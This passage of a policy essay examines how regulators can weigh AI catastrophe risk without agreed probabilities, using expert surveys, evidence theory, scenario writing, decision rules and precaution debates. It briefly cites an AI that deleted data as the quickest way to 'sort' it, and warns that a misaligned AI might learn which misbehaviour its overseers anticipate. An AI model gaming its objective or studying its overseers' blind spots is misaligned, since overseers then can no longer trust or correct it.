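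The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. An agency that wants to know what AI systems will do next year should probably start by extending that trend, then ask experts why it might change. It also can't simply raise every forecast to correct for underestimates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and underestimated revenue growth, but overestimated public attention to AI.

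### What experts forecast now

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The project's first large report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the spread in the answers to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty, so a regulator who picked the right expert would still be left with a wide range. Some of the questions concern milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor think worth forecasting. For instance, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of problems in mathematics.

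In spring 2026 the panel considered AGI, which the institute defined strictly. A commercial system would have to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of such a system before 2100. If it comes, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These estimates are crude, but an agency needs figures like them to compare when a system might arrive with how long a safeguard takes to build.

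The same survey's shorter-term forecasts soon looked out of date. The institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR had added a model that managed 3.1 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours.

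The next survey, in May and June, dealt with harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, depending on how quickly AI improves by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

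In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without any assumption about the speed of AI progress as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

These are still subjective estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to them. But officials can use the split by scenario without treating the figures in either column as exact. A hedge with a break-even probability of 3% by 2050 is worthwhile in one scenario but not in the other, so officials can watch how fast AI is progressing to help judge whether to adopt it.

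The panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters mostly expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Relevant records exist for these more ordinary kinds of event, so the probabilities of the most likely harms on the list are also the easiest to defend.

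Wording can easily distort such surveys. The institute had to revise its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, because the question had asked what panel members would later judge to have happened, but the announcement reported the answers as probabilities of the event itself. In the 2022 tournament's study of the public, changing the question's format moved the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to one in 15 million. Anyone who gives a regulator a survey figure should include the question that was asked.

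AI can make forecasts more cheaply and quickly than people can, but it doesn't supply the missing cases. In September the institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models continually estimate catastrophic risks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on less traditional ones. Alexander's first example is conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Regulators mostly need forecasts of this kind, because they want to know how much a rule would reduce a risk. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms found that they generally matched how often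 events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### In defence of rough numbers

Within weeks, the law professor Matthew Tokson replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He accepts that extinction by AI has no precedent but argues that its components do. Somebody has to build an AI more capable than humans, it has to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and it has to displace humans and drive them to extinction. Computers already surpass people at chess and many other narrow tasks. AI systems have also misbehaved. For example, one found that the quickest way to sort data was to delete it. Humans and invasive animals have wiped out many species. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each component and multiplying the results.

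To take invented numbers, if one official puts the components at 50%, 20% and 10%, the product is 1%. A colleague who puts them at 80%, 50% and 40% gets 16%. Their answers differ by a factor of sixteen, although they differ by at most a factor of four on any component. Each estimate must also assume that the earlier steps have happened, so the second component concerns the goals of a superhuman system, not a chatbot. Tokson's examples show that misalignment and extinction happen, but not how often. Estimating how often systems misbehave would also require counting the ones that didn't.

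The method is therefore good at showing where two people disagree, though it is poor at producing a final number. If two officials agree that superhuman AI is fairly likely and differ mainly over whether it could be controlled, they know to commission research on control. They can also see which component of the estimate a proposed rule would affect.

Tokson also relies on a less well-supported claim, that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave 3%, so most were well below 10%. In the 2026 survey, the median estimate reaches 10% only for 2100 and only if progress is rapid, and that estimate is for a catastrophe that could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive.

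The forecaster Molly Hickman instead defends probabilities as a means of communication. "A serious risk" could mean one in a thousand to one person and one in three to another, and the two might agree or disagree about a policy without noticing the difference. An example that Narayanan and Kapoor use against quantification illustrates her point. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, and conclude that people interpret the same numbers wildly differently. But without the number, nobody would have known how likely she thought doom was. A probability can show what an adviser thinks even when it is nearly worthless as a measurement.

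A reader who commented on the essay raised what may be the most important objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would increase the risk. They partly answer this in a footnote that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that principle doesn't make the risk any smaller. An official who finds a 0.01% and a 2% chance of disaster equally believable should act as if the chance were about 1%, which is still half the higher estimate.

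Another commenter pointed out that almost every figure in this debate depends on assumptions about safeguards. Astronomers can state the chance of an asteroid impact on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 2% may be assuming that governments will act, in which case an official who treats the figure as a reason to relax has misunderstood it. Advisers should have to state what they assume about future safeguards.

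### Belief, plausibility and the half-seen die

Even a carefully worded probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a remedy based on evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that keeps track of ignorance separately.

If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, 1/3 is a reasonable probability for rolling a star. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to the sides you haven't seen. If you looked at them, the probability, Belief and Plausibility would all become the same.

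Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet that adds up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die this is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is

p = C ÷ (C + N)

which ignores whatever is unknown. Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
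|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant, which would make more research pointless. An official can treat that expert's 25% like a forecast of rain and ask only whether the precaution is worth its cost. The second expert has very little evidence, and the 25% is the ratio of two very small amounts of it. If a new study raised C from 0.001 to 0.004, the probability would jump to 57%. An official given this second estimate should fund more research and be wary of any commitment that is hard to reverse.

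Triplets can also change what a disagreement appears to be about. Lohn takes two groups whose probabilities of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%, a factor of 250 apart, and shows that they could have exactly the same Belief in it. With triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], both groups see equally little evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics think they have much more evidence against it. Nobody asked the real groups whether they thought this way, so we don't know if they did.

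The weakness appears when analysts combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, and their evidence is independent. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because neither has offered evidence against catastrophe. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts' triplets try to quantify the unknowable just as much as their probabilities do.

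Lohn also suggests that high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy, which seems risky. Almost any disaster that nobody has studied is highly plausible in this sense, because nobody has collected evidence against it. The best part of the proposal, which requires no mathematics, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts who have to answer both questions can't easily give a probability without revealing how little they know.

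### Writing the disaster before pricing it

All of these methods start with an event that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the bigger problem with advanced AI is that analysts haven't imagined many of the things that could go wrong. When regulators assess a new drug, they worry about liver damage, and doctors already know what that looks like and what it costs. Nobody has a comparable list of known harms for AI, and people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

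They propose that an agency write a detailed story of a catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency would then combine these estimates with what is known from real events, publish the result and write another story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent from cheap, available ingredients, makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through subway cars on a winter morning, when gloves and a mask don't stand out.

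Separating scenario writing from probability estimation matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. A writer whose job is to find new ways for things to go wrong can include unlikely ones, and an underwriter can then put their probability near zero. The details are also useful because each step in the subway story is a place where someone could intervene, for instance by monitoring requests to the AI system or checking laboratories for missing chemicals.

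The US government already does something similar for terrorism. Its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program gives insurers hypothetical attack scenarios and asks what each would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Insurers have to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs.

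This is a precedent for only half of the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues note that the exercise mainly requires insurers to estimate losses. An insurer can do that from a map, a list of policies and the direction of the wind, without knowing how likely an attack on Atlanta is. The likelihood of an attack with an AI-designed nerve agent is much harder to estimate, and underwriters have no more past cases to work from than anyone else.

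The mathematics in the paper doesn't remove this difficulty. It calculates expected loss by multiplying how often an event happens by its average cost. If an event would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and an analyst who would have noticed only 30% of that danger without the exercise misses $1.4 billion of it. Ignoring imaginable disasters therefore leads to underestimates if the underwriters' figures are right on average, but Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that they are. Carpenter and colleagues consider the case where underwriters are as frightened as the writers, and find that false alarms are then more likely in the early rounds. They also warn against responding to a horrifying story with the most restrictive rule available.

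Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because terrorists can read them and a badly misaligned AI system might learn which kinds of misbehaviour its overseers are prepared for. Some would therefore have to stay secret, making them harder for outsiders to check. An agency could start with the part of the method that has been tried before, by describing a specific AI-related disaster to hospitals, banks and power companies and asking what it would cost them, what would fail first and how long repairs would take. Their answers would improve the agency's estimate of the loss and show where a safeguard might reduce it, even if nobody could agree on how likely the disaster was.

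## How can regulators choose without agreed probabilities?

An agency can learn something about the losses from a disaster by asking hospitals, banks and power companies what they would lose, even if it has no estimate of the disaster's probability that it could defend in public. Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing a policy in this situation. The rules compare how each policy would turn out in each possible future, ignoring how likely each future is. But different rules often lead to different policies, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of probability.

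### Three policies in three futures

Suppose a government can take no action on advanced AI, build its capacity to regulate (by hiring experts and setting up a testing body, for example), or strictly restrict AI development now. Progress in AI might be slow, continue at its current pace, or speed up until systems improve faster than anyone can manage. The losses below are invented and include the cost of the policy and the value of any useful products it delays, which is why strict restriction leads to large losses if progress is slow.

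| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Runaway progress | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Build capacity | 1 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| Strict restriction | 20 | 18 | 30 | 30 |

Under maximin, regulators choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is strict restriction, with a worst loss of 30. Officials don't need exact figures to apply the rule, since they only have to rank the outcomes. But the rule considers only each option's worst outcome, so they would still choose restriction even if it lost 29 in both milder futures and capacity building lost nothing in either.

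Minimax regret takes the other outcomes into account. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced there. If progress runs away, the best policy leads to a loss of 30 and taking no action leads to a loss of 100, so taking no action has a regret of 70. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across all futures is smallest.

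| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Runaway progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 9 | 70 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Strict restriction | 20 | 12 | 0 | 20 |

Minimax regret picks capacity building, which is never far from the best choice. Unlike maximin, it requires officials to say how much worse one outcome is than another. Its choice can also depend on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a worldwide halt to AI development, which would lose 60 if progress were slow or continued but only 10 if it ran away. The halt's largest regret is 60, so the rule rejects it. But adding the halt lowers the best possible loss in the runaway future from 30 to 10. This raises the largest regret of capacity building to 35, while restriction's stays at 20, so the rule now picks restriction.

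Adding a future can also change which option is best. Suppose a less careful rival abroad might get ahead. In that future, no action loses 90, capacity building loses 80, and strict restriction loses 110 because it held back the more careful developers. Across all the futures, the worst losses are now 100, 80 and 110, so capacity building is best under both maximin and minimax regret. A maximin argument for strict restriction therefore depends on leaving out the rival, and anyone who makes it should have to explain the omission.

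Another option is to treat every future as equally likely. In the original table, capacity building then has the lowest average loss, at about 17. But if someone divides runaway progress into four varieties, each with the same losses as before, it makes up four of the six futures, and restriction has the lowest average loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls equal weighting essentially arbitrary in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, an article about cases where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not.

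### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making looks for a policy that performs acceptably across many futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes it as a way to make better decisions without making better predictions. Analysts simulate how a proposed policy would perform in many plausible futures and look for what the failures have in common. They can then change the policy to address that weakness and test it again.

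The table is small enough that an analyst can work through every probability of runaway progress by hand and see where the best policy changes, instead of asking experts for a single estimate. Capacity building has the lowest expected loss if that probability is anywhere between 2% and 44%, whatever the probabilities of the other futures. This remains true if the analyst includes the rival. An official who puts the probability at 3% and a colleague who puts it at 40% therefore have no reason to choose different policies.

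Regulators can often settle for a range of probabilities. Sunstein thinks they rarely know nothing about a probability. They may be able to say that a catastrophe is more than 1% but less than 5% likely, even if they can't choose a figure in between. The course notes *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* also give a political reason for working with ranges, which is that whoever controls the assumptions about probability controls the policy conclusion. The notes take this argument from a 2000 paper by Lempert and Schlesinger.

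The analyst should also vary the losses. The most doubtful figure is 45, the loss under capacity building if progress runs away, because it is right only if a well-prepared government could prevent more than half of the damage. If preparation reduced the loss only from 100 to 90, capacity building would be sure to be the best option only at probabilities between about 9% and 17%.

These methods are well established in climate policy. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United Nations' climate panel has increasingly drawn on them over 25 years. Economists have also used maximin and minimax regret in models that link the economy to the climate. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such work, concludes that maximin is often too conservative and that no method for deep uncertainty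 gives policymakers a single answer.

AI policy has so far mostly borrowed the ideas behind robust methods. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites studies that applied robust methods to flood defences and to British state support for nuclear power. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. Despite its title, it doesn't recommend planning only for the worst case.

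Simulating thousands of futures may help regulators less with AI than with floods. Engineers understand how water moves, so a simulated flood can reveal a weakness nobody had noticed. A simulation of advanced AI mostly reflects its author's assumptions. It can still show which assumptions a policy depends on, but a simple table may do that nearly as well.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued about similar choices for decades. Their best-known answer is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before the science is settled. Cases such as asbestos partly motivate these rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and that by the time the proof came, it was often too late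 to prevent severe damage.

The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak one. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

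Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle as a truism that is useful against people who demand proof before they will act. He cites the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who distinguishes four versions. Applied to AI, the mildest would only let regulators act despite uncertainty. A stricter version would keep systems well below the capability level at which testers have found danger. Another would require the best available safeguards unless the developer could show that there was no appreciable risk, and the strictest would ban the system unless the developer could show this. People who agree on precaution may therefore want very different laws.

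Sunstein's main objection is that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow an AI system that could help design drugs. Allowing it might help a terrorist make a weapon, while banning it might delay a cure. If a plausible risk of serious harm rules out a policy, it rules out both of these, along with any compromise that carries a little of each risk. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people look at one danger at a time. They also dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, so they notice the new weapon more readily than the missing cure. Governments are similarly selective about which dangers they guard against. Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

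Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong form does not require eliminating all risk or ignore trade-offs. By shifting the burden of proof, it makes companies investigate the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. This is a good argument for making AI developers test their systems, since they know the most about them and can best afford the research. It is a less persuasive argument for banning any system they cannot prove safe. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose AI system, so a developer might never meet a demanding standard of proof.

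### When the worst case should decide

Some philosophers have tried to defend precaution by limiting it to cases where maximin makes sense. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner builds on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Gardiner's example is a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

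That choice is easy when four conditions hold: you have no reliable probabilities, you care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the option you reject could lead to an outcome you couldn't accept, and the threats are realistic. Strict restriction of AI meets the second condition poorly, because many people care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring, including better medicine. It also may not guarantee a tolerable minimum, since in the table it still loses 30 if progress runs away and 110 if a careless rival gets ahead.

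Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that under Gardiner's conditions many other decision rules give the same answer as maximin, so these easy cases offer little guidance for hard ones. The conditions are also easy to misapply. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met them, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date.

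Sunstein discusses a looser version, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which could justify elaborate measures against potentially horrific risks of unknown probability. Before following maximin, regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, compared with a ban. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which would be silly if the country could easily absorb the loss. A government that followed maximin for a thousand possible catastrophes might also have no money left to address a lesser but still terrible danger that was 90% likely.

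Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. It makes most sense when one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require giving up too much. When an unknown chance of catastrophe makes it unwise to wait and learn more, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, and names AI as a possible example. This position is fair, but it leaves unclear whether "strong" means a testing body or a ban.

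Economists have long complained that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely afraid of risk. Sunstein replies that this complaint assumes the probabilities are known. Regulators can also give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows that this can be done whether or not the probabilities are known. One way is to average each policy's best and worst outcomes. In the original table, capacity building has the best (lowest) score at 23, followed by restriction at 24 and no action at 50. A regulator who gave the worst case slightly more weight would choose restriction.

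Steel offers a more practical test. It starts from the principle that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. A regulator then specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

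Suppose a government adopts this version of the precautionary principle: "if there is a scientifically plausible way for a policy to make a catastrophe more likely, avoid that policy". This rules out unrestricted AI development. It also rules out strict restriction, if restriction could plausibly give the lead to a careless rival. It would probably allow a testing body, since it is hard to see how that would help the rival. Supporters of restriction could raise the standard of evidence so that speculation about the rival no longer counts, but their own evidence of runaway progress would then have to meet the higher standard.

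### Does precaution require strict rules for AI?

Tokson argues that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can do best by choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule known as maximin. On this view, governments should adopt meaningful AI regulation now, and even a flexible wait-and-see approach is too weak. Tokson points to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as areas where policymakers have acted on risks they could only estimate or guess at.

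The argument is a good answer to the claim that regulators must wait for precise numbers, but it doesn't clearly support Tokson's own recommendation. Tokson praises SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as a small step in the right direction. In the original table, maximin supports much stricter regulation than the bill, and with the rival included it supports milder regulation. Tokson also allows that regulation might be unjustified if the innovation likely to be lost outweighed the harms prevented. That is sensible, but it replaces maximin with a comparison of harms and benefits.

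*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction by AI, even though scientists do not agree on how large that risk is. The paper derives this duty from the precautionary principle combined with human rights law, which requires states to protect life. It regards the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment.

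The first step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact legal scope. In 2002 John Graham, explaining the American position, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Amodio writes in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that the principle's application varies widely even within the European Union, where the top court has repeatedly affirmed it. A duty would also leave most of the choice open, since it would mainly rule out doing nothing. A state could say it had complied if it set up a serious testing body or if it banned large training runs.

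In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the most extreme form of precaution, which would prohibit anything that might be dangerous until someone proved it safe. Every revolutionary technology creates some risk, so this rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future. They give more weight to the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. They accept the logic but doubt that it favours restriction, because authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies stopped. The benefits may also be as "infinite" as the risks, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise happen.

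This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the size of the worst case is enough to decide whether to restrict AI. It doesn't show that restriction would do more harm than good, because nobody knows whether AI is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or cause one. Winter and Bullock rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But if a technology had ended humanity, nobody would be alive to record it, so a good record is weak evidence about that danger.

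Their own proposal is to build governments' capacity to regulate while avoiding heavy rules for now. They would spend almost without limit on this, arguing that even a 5% chance of making the transition to advanced AI go slightly better would repay the cost a thousand times over. That argument faces the same objection as Pascal's mugging, because it could justify almost any programme whose supporters claimed a 5% chance of helping. Capacity building looks good in the table because it loses only 1 if progress is slow, but it would look much worse if governments spent without limit.

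### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these rules require a list of what might happen. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that nobody can write a complete list for generative AI, because both the systems and the societies in which people use them are complex and changing. In Howell's view, risk management therefore can't prevent harms that nobody foresaw, and some harm is inevitable while people learn. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, compensation for people who are harmed, and insurance.

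The table shows how much an incomplete list of futures can matter. Suppose that, after officials have considered all four futures, somebody thinks of a fifth, in which thieves steal the testing body's files on how to misuse AI systems and cause losses of 120. Without that body, the losses in this future would be 15 under no action and 18 under restriction. Once this future is added, maximin switches from capacity building to no action and minimax regret switches from capacity building to restriction, so one overlooked possibility is enough to make the rules disagree. A robust analysis would have missed the theft too, but once somebody mentioned it, the obvious next step would be to improve the testing body's security and run the comparison again.

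Amodio agrees with Howell about the problem but proposes nearly the opposite solution. Amodio argues that the EU's AI Act recognizes that AI is unpredictable, yet sorts it into risk categories as if people could know and control its effects. Amodio wants more precaution and a wider range of people involved in deciding what counts as an acceptable risk. So being unable to list every outcome does not by itself favour lighter or heavier regulation.

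Howell's remedies suit harms that someone can pay for. If an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose, a court can order compensation and the insurer can raise the hospital's premium, which gives the hospital a reason to be more careful. These remedies fail if the damage exceeds what the company and its insurer can pay, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. A government could sensibly use them for most AI applications but might still need something else for the most capable systems.

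Regulators also need safeguards that work against harms the safeguards' designers did not foresee. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI to financial markets and power networks, where a small failure can spread from one part to another. They criticize the AI Act for defining systemic risk partly by what is "reasonably foreseeable", since such failures are often hard to foresee. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, and to revise their rules as conditions change. In their example, a regulator might have to stop a widely used automated trading tool that has a flaw before all the losses appear.

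Adaptable rules still require someone to decide when to adapt them. Kolt and colleagues point out that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a system to its list of high-risk uses or remove one. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, because even very detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. But the lack of clear criteria gives officials a lot of discretion, and companies may reasonably want to know in advance what would bring a stricter rule into force.

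Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* accepts that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, and recommends that they work through the options with the public. One reason to involve the public is that the losses in such a table are partly value judgements. The loss of 20 from strict restriction if progress is slow combines delayed medicines, lost profits and delayed changes to jobs. A patient, an investor and a translator would each put a different number on it. If they settled on 10, minimax regret would pick strict restriction across the original three futures.

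## Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

A government that can't settle on the probabilities or the losses could put off its decision until it knows more. Many opponents of early AI rules recommend this, and regulators often deal with new products this way. But the evidence could itself be a disaster, or arrive too late for the government to do much about the problem.

### The Collingridge dilemma

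David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to tell what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars easily, but few people foresaw smog. By 1970 the smog was obvious, but millions of people had moved to places where they needed a car to get to work.

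Winter and Bullock describe the same dilemma for AI. Governments that act too early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, and those that act too late may have missed their chance. They add that earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, while AI advances in months.

Collingridge expected governments to be wrong often, so he preferred decisions that are easy to reverse once somebody notices the mistake, rather than more effort at prediction. This advice applies to regulation too, because a law can be as hard to change as a technology, yet people usually cite the dilemma as a reason to regulate early.

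### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. In a classic 1974 analysis, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that nobody could restore once a developer had built on it. They argued that even a developer who doesn't mind risk should want more than a break-even return before building there, because a developer who waits can still build next year, when people know more about what the area is worth.

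Opponents of early regulation can apply the same reasoning to laws, which are also hard to undo. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensing law for advanced AI would cost $20 billion, and that there is a 25% chance the systems are dangerous, in which case the law would prevent $100 billion of harm. Passing the law now is worth $5 billion on average (25% of $100 billion, minus the cost), so it passes a cost-benefit test. But suppose the government will learn within a year whether the danger is real, and that a law passed then would still prevent $90 billion of harm. The government would pay for the law only if it was needed, for a benefit of $70 billion after subtracting the cost. Waiting is therefore worth 25% of $70 billion, or $17.5 billion on average, which is more than passing the law now.

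Irreversible harm can make acting now the better choice. During the year of waiting, thieves might copy a model's weights, and no later law could recall the copies. If a law passed after that year would prevent only $30 billion of harm, waiting is worth $2.5 billion and the government should act now. If it would prevent $40 billion, waiting and acting now are equally good.

The government might also be able to pass a law that is easy to repeal. Suppose that if the systems proved safe, it could repeal the law after a year, having spent only $2 billion.

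| Policy | Value if a late law prevents $90 billion | Value if a late law prevents $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $17.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Pass an easily repealed law now | $18.5 billion | $18.5 billion |

The law that is easy to repeal does best in both cases, though only by a small margin in the first. These figures assume that the government will know by the end of the year whether the systems are dangerous. If it waited and still did not know, it would face the same decision with less to gain. The permanent law would then be worth only $2.5 billion, even in the better case.

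### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) combine learning and irreversible harm in one economic model. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, and if it is, a disaster will reveal this at an unpredictable time. Each sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models after discovering that students learn less with them.

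Let μ be the probability that a technology is dangerous, and λ the yearly rate at which disaster arrives if it is. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20% and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. One year without a disaster then lowers μ only to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%.

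A sector should switch to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. α is the sector's suitability for the new technology, δ is its damage after a disaster, η is the chance that it can't switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side multiplies the chance of getting stuck by the resulting loss, which consists of the old technology's lost output and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

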